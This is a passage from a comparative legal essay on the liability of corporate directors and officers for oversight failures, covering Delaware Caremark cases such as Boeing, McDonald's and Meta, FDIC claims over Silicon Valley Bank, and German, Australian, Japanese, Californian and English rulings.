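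Suppose the hospital-records company has the widest clause the statute allows. Shareholders sue in its name, alleging that the directors and the chief executive were grossly negligent about the server. If the facts in the complaint support only gross negligence by a director, the clause shields him from damages and the judge dismisses him from the case without a trial on how careless he was. If they support an inference that he knew he was neglecting his duty, the claim is for disloyalty and the clause does not protect him.

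The chief executive has less protection than the directors. Until August 2022, no clause could protect officers. A clause can now free her from damages for carelessness when shareholders sue over their own injury, for example because a misleading document led them to accept too low a price in a merger. It cannot free her in a derivative suit, so she can still be held liable for gross negligence over the server. If she also sits on the board, the clause protects only what she did as a director in such a suit.

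| Fault | Director | Officer, in a derivative suit | Officer, in shareholders' own claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence | Clause can remove damages | Damages remain possible | Clause can remove damages |
| Bad faith | Damages remain possible | Damages remain possible | Damages remain possible |

The statute lets a clause cover only holders of listed senior posts (such as chief executive and chief financial officer), the highest-paid executives, and those who have consented in writing. A security chief will often fall outside these groups, even if the company calls that person an officer.

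In practice, officers are safer in derivative suits than the table suggests. Shareholders can bypass the board only if at least half the directors could not judge impartially whether to sue. Shareholders often try to meet this test by showing that those directors are likely to be liable themselves, but carelessness that a clause excuses does not count. If the directors were only grossly negligent, they usually keep control of the claim against the chief executive and can decide not to bring it. The bad-faith rule for directors therefore also protects careless officers, unless someone else takes over the claim.

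### Officers after McDonald's

In the McDonald's litigation in January 2023, Laster held explicitly for the first time that officers owe a duty of oversight. The duty normally covers only the officer's own area, though a sufficiently serious problem elsewhere might require a report to a superior. Like a director, an officer breaches the duty only by acting in bad faith.

Dealing with sexual harassment was part of the head of personnel's job. The shareholders pointed to a 2018 strike over harassment and to complaints that restaurant workers had made to a federal agency. They also alleged that he had harassed employees himself, which made it easier to infer that he had knowingly ignored the problem.

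Laster considered the directors separately in March. He accepted that they had received red flags, but they had worked with management on new policies and training and had hired outside consultants. In a passage that Zurn later quoted, he wrote that judges presume that a decision about how to respond to a red flag is loyal and informed. He dismissed the claims against the directors. Because they faced no substantial threat of liability, they could decide whether the company should sue its former head of personnel, so Laster dismissed that claim as well.

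A bankruptcy removed this obstacle in the case of Teligent, the drug company whose two former officers allegedly failed to pass on warnings. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery let the claims against them continue but dismissed other claims that were based on red flags. It did not find anyone liable. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) treats the ruling as a warning to boards and officers about compliance.

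Shareholders can sometimes pursue an oversight claim without the board's consent even when the company is not bankrupt. In January 2026 the Court of Chancery allowed an oversight suit over sexual misconduct to proceed against a company's directors and its chief executive. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) calls such misconduct a rare basis for these claims. The McDonald's case may have established that sexual misconduct can support an oversight suit, but the directors in that case avoided liability because they had responded to it.

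### Boeing's two cases

Boeing's directors have faced oversight claims twice, with opposite results. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, let a shareholder suit against the directors proceed. The shareholders alleged that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety and had ignored a red flag, the first crash. JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* quotes her finding, on the facts alleged, that the board "publicly lied about if and how it monitored" the aircraft's safety.

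The case settled two months later for $237.5 million, payable to Boeing. The company also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair, and to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

On January 5, 2024, a door plug came off a Boeing plane over Oregon. Workers at Boeing's factory in Washington state had removed four bolts to repair faulty rivets, and nobody put them back. None of the workers there that day had experience with door plugs, and they did not record the removal or arrange a quality inspection. The pilots landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The Federal Aviation Administration's audit then listed 97 alleged failures to comply with its requirements.

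This time the shareholders argued that the safety reports reaching the board were red flags and that the directors had ignored them. They could hardly argue that the board had no system for monitoring safety, because it discussed safety at every meeting and the new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024.

Zurn thought many of the reports concerned ordinary business risks, such as the difficulty of hiring experienced staff after the pandemic. Others described real compliance problems, including unapproved parts, but the shareholders had not connected these with the door plug. The directors had also heard that the aviation regulator had opened inquiries, but the complaint did not show they knew that any of the inquiries concerned missing records of removed parts, one of the failures behind the accident.

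The shareholders had a better argument about "stamping", in which workers certify that they have completed a manufacturing step. Some workers were doing this incorrectly. In 2023 management reported that the problem had remained steady since 2021 and that its remedies had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". It also described new training and an investigation of the causes. Zurn concluded that the board had heard about "an ongoing risk that management was working up and iteratively addressing", and that this did not signal a need for the directors to step in.

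She adopted the defendants' point that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". If every reported problem counted as a red flag, a board that demanded detailed reports would create evidence against itself, and a sensible lawyer might advise it to ask for fewer. That concern is serious, but her approach also gives considerable protection to directors who hear the same bad news every year along with a new plan to address it.

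The shareholders also alleged that the board knowingly set production targets that Boeing could not meet safely and legally. They relied on a 2011 ruling about Massey Energy, a coal company whose leaders had allegedly chosen to put miners at risk and break safety laws to save money. Zurn found nothing comparable at Boeing. The company had delayed production increases several times because of defects and supply problems, which suggested that its leaders were not pursuing the targets regardless of the consequences.

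Yim and colleagues read her decision as a return to a narrower view of oversight liability. They contrast it with *Brewer v. Turner* (2025), a case about Regions Bank in which Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick held that several weaker warnings could together amount to a red flag. McCormick also allowed an inference of bad faith even though the bank's directors had responded, because they took a year and a half to stop an illegal practice. The two rulings are easier to reconcile than this contrast suggests, because Regions' board had allegedly put off obeying the law until it could replace the lost revenue, while Boeing's shareholders could not show that their board had made any such choice.

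### The Meta settlement and the Blue Bell trial

The first oversight case to reach trial ended on its second day. Meta's shareholders accused Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders of ignoring warnings about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Meta had paid a $5 billion fine. The shareholders wanted the defendants to personally reimburse $8 billion (DLA Piper, 2025).

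The trial opened on July 16, 2025, and the parties announced a settlement the next day, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify. They settled for $190 million, less than 2.5% of what the shareholders had sought. The court had approved the settlement by April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). Scott+Scott's *Case Study*, an account by some of the shareholders' lawyers, adds that Meta agreed to reform its whistleblower programme and its rules on insider trading and directors' independence. Because the case settled, the judge did not decide whether the defendants had acted in bad faith.

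Blue Bell's leaders, who lacked the insurance that often pays for settlements, went through a full trial in February and March 2026. The evidence was more mixed than the complaint. Paul Kruse, the former chief executive, testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that the board met every month (Bloomberg Law, *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices*, 2026). But Andy Kollman, the vice-president of operations, testified that the company had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time had stopped further tests and sent the products out for sale (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026).

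Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook, the trial judge, repeatedly asked about the US Army, an important customer that had complained about sanitation. During closing arguments on July 28, he asked whether a system of "loose, unwritten expectations", in which managers decided what to report, could satisfy *Marchand*. James Yoch, a lawyer for the leaders, replied that food-safety information had reached the board. He added that even an utter failure of oversight would not make the directors liable unless they knew they were failing in their duty.

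If Cook accepts that a judge can infer knowledge from the absence of any real system, shareholders will have a practical way to win at trial. Otherwise, they will need separate evidence of what each director was thinking, which very few will find. Cook had not ruled by August 17, when Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Victory, Blue Bell Trial Shape Board Oversight Duties* (2026) said a decision might come later in the year. An earlier Bloomberg Law article, *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), called a win for the directors "highly probable", despite the court's evident surprise at some of the testimony.

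### A rule that shareholders almost never satisfy

Critics question whether oversight is really a duty if breaching it almost never leads to liability. Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, examined every Delaware oversight case since Allen's ruling and concluded that the supposed revolution is "more rhetoric than reality". Boards have changed their practices because they believe the courts have become stricter, but judges rarely impose liability. When Meta settled, Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* noted that no shareholder had ever won a claim that a board had no oversight at all.

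Claims became more likely to survive a motion to dismiss after *Marchand*. Pollman (2019), in *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience*, counted only "a small handful" that had done so in more than a decade. In the next nine rulings, four claims survived, according to *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023). But surviving dismissal only allows a case to continue. The same article reviewed 21 trial court opinions and still considered the claims difficult to plead.

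*Splitting Caremark's Atom* criticises the courts for generally requiring a breach of law, which can leave even a catastrophic failure to monitor an ordinary business risk outside the rule. If two boards were equally inattentive to equally dangerous systems, but only one company happened to break a regulation, only that company's board would face a serious claim.

Defenders of the rule seldom deny that liability is rare. Wachtell Lipton, which advises many boards, welcomed the Boeing ruling because it showed that a documented, good-faith effort still protects directors. On this view, the rule succeeds if directors avoid liability by setting up committees and reading reports. Zurn similarly described the doctrine, quoting an earlier opinion, as "a prod towards the greater exercise of care". Charles Elson, a retired law professor who served on a special committee at Blue Bell, told Bloomberg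 Law that the ruling gave directors "a little more comfort" but that they still had to be vigilant.

Some support for the rule has more to do with Delaware's interests than with its merits. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) notes that rival states have been trying to attract companies by arguing that Delaware is too hard on directors. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* quotes a lawyer who thought a verdict for the directors could help Delaware's court compete with Nevada and Texas. This competition may explain why Delaware would keep the rule, but it does not show that the rule is right.

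The threat of a judgment has produced large settlements, an effect of the rule that its critics understate. Boeing and Meta together recovered $427.5 million without their shareholders winning a verdict. The threat is strongest when the evidence is bad enough for a suit to survive dismissal, so it puts the most pressure on boards that have done almost nothing.

The Delaware rule does much less to improve a board that already has a system but runs it poorly. Jim Beha, a lawyer at Baker Botts, told Bloomberg Law that all the evidence Zurn highlighted came from Boeing's internal records, and he advised boards to document their work. Much of that evidence existed because the 2021 settlement had required the safety committee and the regular reports. Those reforms had been in place for nearly two years when the door plug came off.

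## Liability for serious carelessness towards the company

A Delaware board that has a reporting system but runs it very badly usually owes its company no damages. A stricter view is that directors and officers should pay for the damage when their supervision was seriously careless, even if they meant well. US federal law applies this standard to the leaders of failed banks. In Germany, Australia and Japan, even ordinary negligence can be enough.

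### The comparison with surgeons

A surgeon who leaves a swab inside a patient is liable for negligence even if she meant well. Supporters of the stricter view see no reason to treat a chief executive more leniently, since he earns more than most surgeons and has a large staff to advise him.

The comparison with surgeons is imperfect, but it fits many security decisions better than it fits product launches. Thousands of surgeons have done the same operation, so an expert can tell a court what a competent one would have done. A company deciding whether to launch a particular product at a particular time is making a choice nobody has made before. Companies repair exposed servers every day, however, so experts can describe how long a careful company takes.

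A bad-faith test rewards directors for not knowing about risks, whereas failing to ask about them can itself be a breach under a gross negligence standard.

Economists and lawyers have usually argued that executives already have a reason to be careful, because much of their pay depends on the share price. Holger Spamann (2016), in *Monetary Liability for Breach of the Duty of Care*, accepts that good corporate governance generally excludes damages for carelessness, but does not treat this as a matter of principle. He argues that an outside investigation of an executive's decisions could usefully supplement pay based on share prices or accounts. The working-paper version adds that the right mix of performance pay and partial liability could expose executives to less risk than performance pay alone, and give them better reasons to take sensible risks.

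Suppose the chief executive of the hospital-records company owns $10 million of its shares, and a breach cuts the price by 20%. She loses $2 million whether she ignored a memo about the server or the intruder used a flaw nobody could have found. Now suppose she owns $5 million of shares but must also pay $1 million if a court finds her seriously careless. She still loses $2 million if she ignored the memo, but only $1 million if she was unlucky.

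Liability for carelessness works only if courts can tell carelessness from bad luck at a reasonable cost. Spamann thinks it usually isn't worthwhile, because litigation is expensive and the gain from better incentives is limited. His reasoning therefore doesn't support damages in every case, but it leaves room for exceptions, and he thinks it explains many that already exist. Banks are a plausible exception. Their shareholders cannot lose more than they invested, and a deposit insurer covers much of the remaining loss, so paying executives in shares can encourage them to take too much risk.

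### Failed banks in the United States

In 1989, during a wave of savings bank failures, Congress passed the rule now in section 1821(k) of title 12 of the US Code. It allows the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, to recover damages from a bank's directors and officers for gross negligence or worse. State law defines gross negligence, but a state cannot abolish the liability. An exculpation clause therefore does not protect a bank director from this claim.

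In *Atherton v. FDIC* (1997), regulators sued the former leaders of a New Jersey savings bank over bad loans. The defendants argued that the federal statute protected them from any claim for less than gross negligence. The US Supreme Court held that the statute sets only a minimum standard, so if a state makes bank leaders liable for ordinary negligence, the FDIC can use the state's rule.

The largest current test of this liability concerns Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion of assets when it collapsed in March 2023. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term government bonds and mortgage-backed securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. When customers learned of the losses, they rushed to withdraw their money.

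In January 2025 the FDIC sued six former executives and 11 former directors of Silicon Valley Bank for gross negligence and breach of their duties. The FDIC alleges that they ignored the bank's own risk policies to raise short-term profit and the share price (Claims Journal, 2025). Lawyers for Laura Izurieta, a former chief risk officer, told Claims Journal that suing her was "outrageous" because she had given sound advice and left almost a year before the bank collapsed. In October 2025 Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure* (2025). The case was still pending at the end of August 2026.

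By then another judge had considered much of the same conduct. The bank's former parent company wanted $1.71 billion of deposits back from the FDIC, which replied that the parent's officers had caused greater losses by mismanaging the bank. Before the trial, Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the US District Court for the Northern District of California had to decide which standard of liability applied to those officers. Her *Order Granting FDIC's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) held that California's business judgment rule protects only directors, and that officers can be liable for ordinary negligence. The parent argued that California's highest court would probably follow Delaware and protect officers too. Freeman found no California ruling that had done so and at least half a dozen that had refused.

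At the trial, the bank's former finance chief, Daniel Beck, conceded that months before it failed, the bank had taken "excessive risks" by its own definition (Law360, *Ex-SVB Exec Concedes 'Excessive Risks' As FDIC Trial Opens*). The bank's parent company argued that regulators were using hindsight to attack reasonable decisions (Sanneh, 2026, *SVB, FDIC begin trial over $1.7 billion in deposits*). Freeman ruled for the FDIC on August 28, 2026, finding that Beck, the treasurer and others had been negligent, with the board's encouragement (Stempel, 2026, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*).

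The ruling gives the FDIC only limited help in its suit against the 17 individuals. None of them was a defendant before Freeman, so her findings do not bind them, and Wise can disagree with her about the law. Banking Dive also quotes Freeman's conclusion that the officers took excessive risks "for the benefit of the Holding Company and adversely to the Bank", which goes beyond carelessness and resembles disloyalty. But if Wise adopts her view of California law, the executives could be liable for ordinary negligence while the outside directors keep more protection.

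### Germany and the burden of proof

Section 93 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act requires members of a company's management board to show the care of a diligent and conscientious manager. Members who fail to do so, even through ordinary negligence, must compensate the company. The section's business judgment rule protects a manager who could reasonably believe that he was acting on adequate information and for the company's good, but it does not cover a decision to break the law.

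If the parties dispute whether a manager took proper care, the manager must prove that he did. The company needs to show only that it suffered a loss through conduct that might have been a breach of duty. Gaps in the records therefore tend to hurt the manager, especially one who left years ago and no longer has the files.

German companies have a separate supervisory board, which appoints the managers and decides whether to sue them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1997 that this board must normally pursue a claim that is likely to succeed. In Delaware, directors have much more freedom to decide against suing an officer.

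In the best-known judgment on weak supervision, a Munich regional court in December 2013 ordered Heinz-Joachim Neubürger, a former finance chief of the engineering group Siemens, to pay the company €15 million. Employees had used secret funds to bribe foreign officials, and Siemens had paid heavy fines. The court held that Neubürger had breached his duty by failing to make sure that the company had an effective system for preventing bribery, even though he had repeatedly heard about suspicious payments. Nobody had clear responsibility for compliance, and the staff who handled it lacked the power to investigate and punish offenders. The court did not find that Neubürger had paid or approved any bribes.

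The court held that every member of the management board shared responsibility for the system, so Neubürger could not excuse himself by blaming his colleagues. If the others would not fix it, he had to keep pressing them and, if necessary, go to the supervisory board.

On similar facts, Delaware shareholders would have to show that Neubürger knew he was neglecting his duty. The Munich court asked whether the system was good enough and whether he had done enough to improve it. Its ruling does not bind other German courts, and no higher court reviewed it because Neubürger settled for €2.5 million after appealing.

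### Australia and the Star casino

Section 180 of Australia's Corporations Act requires directors and officers to use the care and diligence of a reasonable person with the same position and responsibilities, in a company in the same circumstances. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the companies regulator, can ask a court to penalise a person who breaches this duty and ban them from managing companies, so enforcement does not depend on the board's willingness to sue.

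In *ASIC v. Healey* (2011), directors of the shopping-centre group Centro had approved accounts that classified about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Managers and outside auditors had missed the error, and the board papers were very long. The Federal Court still held the directors liable, because they knew about the debts and could have spotted the error by reading the accounts carefully. The outside directors received no fine or ban. The chief executive paid A$30,000, and the finance chief received a two-year ban.

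ASIC's case against the casino company Star Entertainment was about supervision more generally. Star's largest junket operator, Suncity, brought wealthy gamblers to its Sydney casino and had a private gaming room there. Executives received repeated warnings of possible money laundering and criminal links. Star also let customers pay for gambling with China UnionPay cards, which UnionPay prohibited, and misled its bank about the practice. Customers obtained more than A$900 million this way between 2013 and 2019, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026).

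ASIC sued 11 directors and officers in December 2022. Two executives admitted breaches before the trial. In March 2026 Justice Michael Lee found that the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had also breached section 180. Bekier had failed to deal properly with a report by the accounting firm KPMG on Star's weak controls against money laundering, and to tell the board about the card problem. Martin had approved a false email to the bank. Lee described her conduct as "grossly negligent" in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* (2026).

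| Executive | Penalty | Ban from managing companies |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias Bekier, chief executive | A$700,000 | 6 years |
| Paula Martin, chief legal and risk officer | A$400,000 | 7 years |
| Gregory Hawkins, chief casino officer (admitted breaches) | A$180,000 | 18 months |
| Harry Theodore, finance chief (admitted a breach) | A$60,000 | 9 months |

Bekier and Martin filed appeals in July, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026).

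Bekier claimed the protection of Australia's business judgment rule for his handling of the junkets. The defence failed because he testified that he had not considered the matter, so there was no decision to protect, as the law firm Mallesons explains in *Section 180 in action*. In Delaware, by contrast, not having thought about a risk can help a defendant.

Lee dismissed the claims against all seven outside directors. They could rely on managers unless something they knew, or should have noticed, would make a careful director suspicious. He thought ASIC had relied partly on hindsight and had faulted them for not taking steps more drastic than a reasonable director would have taken. He was still unimpressed by the board, whose minutes contained little sign of hard questioning. He also rejected the excuse that the board papers were too long to read, because directors can control how much they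 receive. He added that directors may use AI to help digest the papers but must still exercise their own judgment.

### The Tepco litigation

In March 2011 an earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami about 15 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco). The water knocked out the power that cooled the reactors, and three of them melted down.

Japanese directors must compensate their company if they neglect their duties, and ordinary negligence can be enough. In 2012 Tepco shareholders brought a derivative suit against five former leaders. Nuclear Engineering International lists them as the chairman, the president, two vice-presidents and a managing director. The shareholders wanted them to pay Tepco more than 23 trillion yen ($160 billion).

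Much of the case depended on a 2002 government assessment of earthquake risks. Calculations made for Tepco in 2008, based on that assessment, showed that a tsunami at the plant could exceed 15 metres. Instead of ordering new defences, the executives asked a society of civil engineers to study the method, and that study was unfinished when the tsunami struck.

In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of the five former executives to pay Tepco 13.3 trillion yen, probably the largest civil award in Japanese history, according to AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025). The judges considered the assessment reliable enough to require action. They thought there had been time to make important buildings and rooms watertight, and that doing so could have prevented the disaster.

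The Tokyo High Court overturned the award on June 6, 2025, holding that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size (JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025)). The court found that the predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures (MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025)). The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

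The criminal case also failed. Prosecutors had declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel forced a trial of the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and the two vice-presidents, Ichiro Takekuro and Sakae Muto, for negligence causing death and injury. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019, and an appeal court agreed in 2023. Katsumata died in 2024. CNIC's *News Watch*, published by a Japanese anti-nuclear group, records that the Supreme Court upheld the other two acquittals in March 2025.

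The 2023 acquittals are easier to reconcile with the previous year's civil award than The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs* suggests. Criminal guilt requires stronger proof, and the courts also considered different precautions. The criminal judges in 2019 asked whether the executives should have shut the plant until its defences were ready, while the civil judges in 2022 asked about watertight doors.

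A warning may justify a cheaper precaution even if it doesn't justify closing a power station. Suppose the 2002 assessment implied a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident costing Tepco 13.3 trillion yen. The expected loss under Learned Hand's formula would be 13.3 billion yen a year, or roughly $90 million. Idling six reactors could easily cost more than that, while watertight doors would probably cost much less. A court that stops once it finds the disaster unforeseeable never compares the cost of each precaution with the expected loss.

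Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, called the High Court's reasoning "logically flawed". He argued that under that reasoning no executive could ever be liable for ignoring the danger of earthquakes and tsunamis, because nobody can yet predict them (IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*). He overstates it, because a firmer or more urgent warning could still create liability. But with very rare disasters, a firm warning may never come. Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely but extremely damaging. The High Court's answer seems to be very little. Most data breaches are a different problem, because intruders constantly look for exposed servers and a routine scan can find one before they do.

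### Would good directors refuse to serve?

The main objection to these rules is that able people will avoid boards, or stay and take too few risks. The 2022 Tepco award makes that fear understandable, because no individual could pay $90 billion. Being sued also burdens people who win. Star's outside directors waited more than three years for a court to clear them. Bekier testified that recruiters had told him the case had effectively ended his chances of a senior job anywhere in the world.

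The outcomes so far are milder than the objection suggests, especially for outside directors, who received no penalty in *Healey* and won in *Star*. Neubürger settled for a sixth of the judgment against him, and the High Court cancelled the Tepco award. In the United States, the FDIC's *Professional Liability Annual Report for 2025* (2026) lists only $4.4 million recovered from claims against directors and officers that year, although few banks have failed recently. Companies in all these countries still fill their boards, but that doesn't show how many good candidates declined.

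A cap on damages would remove much of the fear. Japan's Companies Act lets companies limit an outside director's liability to two years' pay, except in cases of gross negligence. Suppose a legislature extended such a cap to gross negligence, and a director earning $300,000 a year faced a 1% chance of liability for a $50 million loss. Her expected cost would fall from $500,000 to $6,000. The company would recover little of its loss, but a cap would still fit Spamann's argument, which is based on giving leaders better incentives rather than on full compensation.

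None of these rules is meant to compensate injured outsiders. German and Japanese damages go to the company, and Australian penalties go to the government. The FDIC's recoveries go to the failed bank's estate, which helps its creditors. If the 2022 award had been upheld, people who lost their homes near Fukushima would have gained only if the money had helped Tepco pay compensation it already owed them.

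## Liability to injured outsiders for one's own part in the harm

Under American law, injured outsiders have their own claim for compensation against any officer or director who personally took part in the wrong.

The rule comes from the law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf. Section 7.01 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* makes an agent liable for his own torts even when he commits them for his employer. He can be liable for directing an act that others carry out. For example, a plant manager who tells workers to pour solvent into a neighbour's stream is liable alongside the company. The California Law Revision Commission, in a comment on nonprofit associations, likewise counts "directing or authorizing" a tort as tortious conduct.

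A chief executive is liable to injured outsiders only for her own conduct, not merely because she holds office. A company is liable for the torts its employees commit at work because it employs them, but the chief executive is not their employer.

### The lights at Village Green

In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Assn*, Broussard (1986) explained how this rule applies to a board. An intruder had attacked Frances T. in her condominium on the night she obeyed the directors' order to disconnect her outdoor lights. The trial judge had dismissed her suit before hearing any evidence, so the Supreme Court of California had to assume her account was true.

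By that account, the directors had plenty of warning. In early 1980, during the crime wave, the board began looking into the lighting. The association's newsletter urged residents to keep their porch lights on so that neighbours could see prowlers. After a burglar entered the plaintiff's home in April, the newsletter printed her view that better lighting would have prevented it. She passed on her neighbours' formal request for more lights and sent a reminder in August, but the board did nothing.

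She then put up her own lights. The site manager told her to remove them because they broke the association's rules, and on October 1 she asked the board to let her keep them until it improved the general lighting. The board gave her five days to take them down. The new lights shared a circuit with the old ones, so when she cut the power on October 8, both sets went off.

Broussard found two possible grounds for negligence. The directors had made a break-in more likely by ordering her to disconnect the lights at once, and they had left a known danger in place for about six months after they started investigating it.

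The directors replied that the business judgment rule, which California had written into its statutes, protected them. Justice Stanley Mosk agreed in a dissent. He argued that almost every board decision affects both the company and outsiders, so directors who owe outsiders a stricter duty must in practice always meet it. The leniency meant to attract people to boards would then be worthless, and condominium owners were already reluctant to serve.

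Broussard answered that the usual reasons for leniency do not apply to an injured outsider, who normally neither chose the risk nor received anything for bearing it. Judges have long experience deciding whether someone exposed another person to unreasonable danger, even if they may be poor at reviewing business strategy. He also noted that California lets a company reimburse a director who acted in good faith but is liable to an outsider. The legislature evidently expected that well-meaning directors could be liable.

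Mosk was right that directors would have to meet the stricter standard whenever a decision could injure someone. That is a real burden on unpaid volunteers who run a block of flats, but the objection is much weaker when the defendant is a technology executive with a large salary and a legal department.

The majority limited the directors' liability. Their general authority to manage the association did not create a duty to everyone its activities might hurt, because a claimant could then blame the board for nearly anything the association did. A director could be liable only if his conduct was "clearly unreasonable" given what he knew at the time. Frances T. would also have to prove her case against each director separately, so one who had opposed the order could escape liability.

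The courts' reluctance to hold leaders personally liable for financial loss matters more for data breaches. The court in *Broussard* took it from an earlier case, *Haidinger-Hayes*, in which a client sued a company and its president for handling the client's business negligently. Although the president had clearly taken part, the court held only the company liable, partly because the client's loss was purely financial. A hospital that spends millions of dollars responding to a supplier's breach could face the same obstacle if it sued the supplier's chief executive.

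### Why failing to supervise is the hard case

Chief Justice Rose Bird agreed with Broussard but wrote separately about the directors' failure to act. Ordering a resident to turn off her lights creates a new danger, and anyone who creates a danger must take care not to hurt the people it foreseeably threatens. Leaving a courtyard dark fails to remove an existing danger, but the common law does not generally require people to protect strangers, so a passer-by who noticed the dark courtyard would have had no duty to act.

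Directors, unlike passers-by, have a duty to supervise, but they normally owe it to the company. Someone injured by their poor supervision must show that they owed her a duty too. Bird used a test from *Johnson v. Schneider*, a Louisiana case about dusty air in a workplace. Under that test, the company must have owed the injured person a duty and delegated it to the officer or director, who must have accepted it. On the facts alleged, Village Green's directors met the test because the association had to protect residents from foreseeable crime and its rules put the board in charge of the shared areas.

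Suppose a fault in the hospital-records company's software hides allergy warnings, and a nurse gives a patient a drug that nearly kills him. If the company had made its head of safety responsible for such faults, Bird's test would point to the head of safety first, even if he had no power to delay a release. Broussard's approach, which concentrates on people who knew of a hazard and could have fixed it, would point to the chief executive if she had read the head of safety's warning and refused to pay for a repair.

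Lawyers can often describe the same software failure as an act or an omission. Failing to test an update is an omission, but approving its release is an act, so the patient's lawyer would emphasise the approval if the chief executive gave it. If she left releases to her staff and heard nothing about the fault, the patient would have to rely on her failure to supervise them.

### English law and the essential facts

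English law gives more protection to a director who did not know what was wrong. In *Lifestyle Equities CV and another v Ahmed and another*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in May 2024, a brother and sister were directors of Hornby Street, a company that sold clothes marked "Santa Monica Polo Club" with pictures of polo players on horseback. The owner of the "Beverly Hills Polo Club" trademarks sued both the company and the directors, as No5 Chambers' *Lifestyle Equities CV v Ahmed* (2024) explains.

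Trademark infringement is a strict liability tort, so the company could be liable without knowing it had done anything wrong. According to Mondaq, lawyers had generally understood that directors who caused such a tort were strictly liable too. The lower courts had ordered the siblings to account for profits, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that order. It held that an accessory, someone who helps to bring about another's tort, is liable only if they know the essential facts that make the act wrongful. Clyde & Co (2024) notes that this requirement applies both to a director who procures the tort and to one who carries out a shared plan with the company.

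The ruling applies well beyond trademarks. According to *The Mental Element of Accessory Liability in Tort* (2025), a comment in the Cambridge Law Journal, it recognises a general principle that accessory liability is never strict. The court also refused to create special rules for directors. Leung asks whether this now makes too many directors liable, because those who know the essential facts can be liable like anybody else. That result seems fair, since a director who knows he is helping to cause a wrong has little claim to special treatment.

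The table shows how both approaches apply to the allergy warnings if the company was negligent towards the patient and the chief executive's conduct contributed to the patient's injury.

| What the chief executive did | California | England, as an accessory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered engineers to switch off the warnings, knowing what they were for | Probably liable | Probably liable |
| Ordered them to switch off a function without finding out that it produced the warnings | Liable if not finding out was clearly unreasonable | Not liable |
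| Read that the warnings were failing and did nothing | Probably liable if she could have had the fault fixed | Doubtful, because she did not help to cause the fault |
| Never asked whether the software was safe | Probably not liable | Not liable |

An English claimant could still argue that the chief executive personally owed the patient a duty of care and breached it. She would then be liable for her own tort, so the knowledge requirement for accessories would not protect her. But it would be hard to prove that she had taken on a duty to a patient she had never met.

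Reddy (2025), in *Lifestyle Equities*, observes that English claimants often sue directors because they fear the company will become insolvent.

### The claims against Mark Zuckerberg

In hundreds of lawsuits before a federal court in Oakland, California, plaintiffs accuse Meta and other social media companies of designing their platforms to make children use them compulsively. In 25 of the suits, the plaintiffs also sued Zuckerberg personally, alleging that he had concealed the dangers.

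In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant Mark Zuckerberg's Motion to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2024), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers first considered whether Zuckerberg had broken a duty of his own. The plaintiffs confirmed that they were relying on what he had left out of his public statements. Under the laws of the 13 states involved, leaving something out is wrongful only if the speaker has a duty to disclose it, and she found that he had no such duty. The duty normally depends on a special relationship or a transaction between the parties, and these plaintiffs had only used Meta's products and perhaps heard him speak in public. They argued that his fame had made him the trusted voice of Meta, but she replied that this would impose a duty on anyone the public recognised.

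The judge let the plaintiffs try again on the theory that Mark Zuckerberg had taken part in Meta's concealment. *Mark Zuckerberg's Motion to Dismiss Personal Injury Plaintiffs' Corporate-Officer Liability Claims* (2024) argued that an omission cannot amount to participating in or directing a tort.

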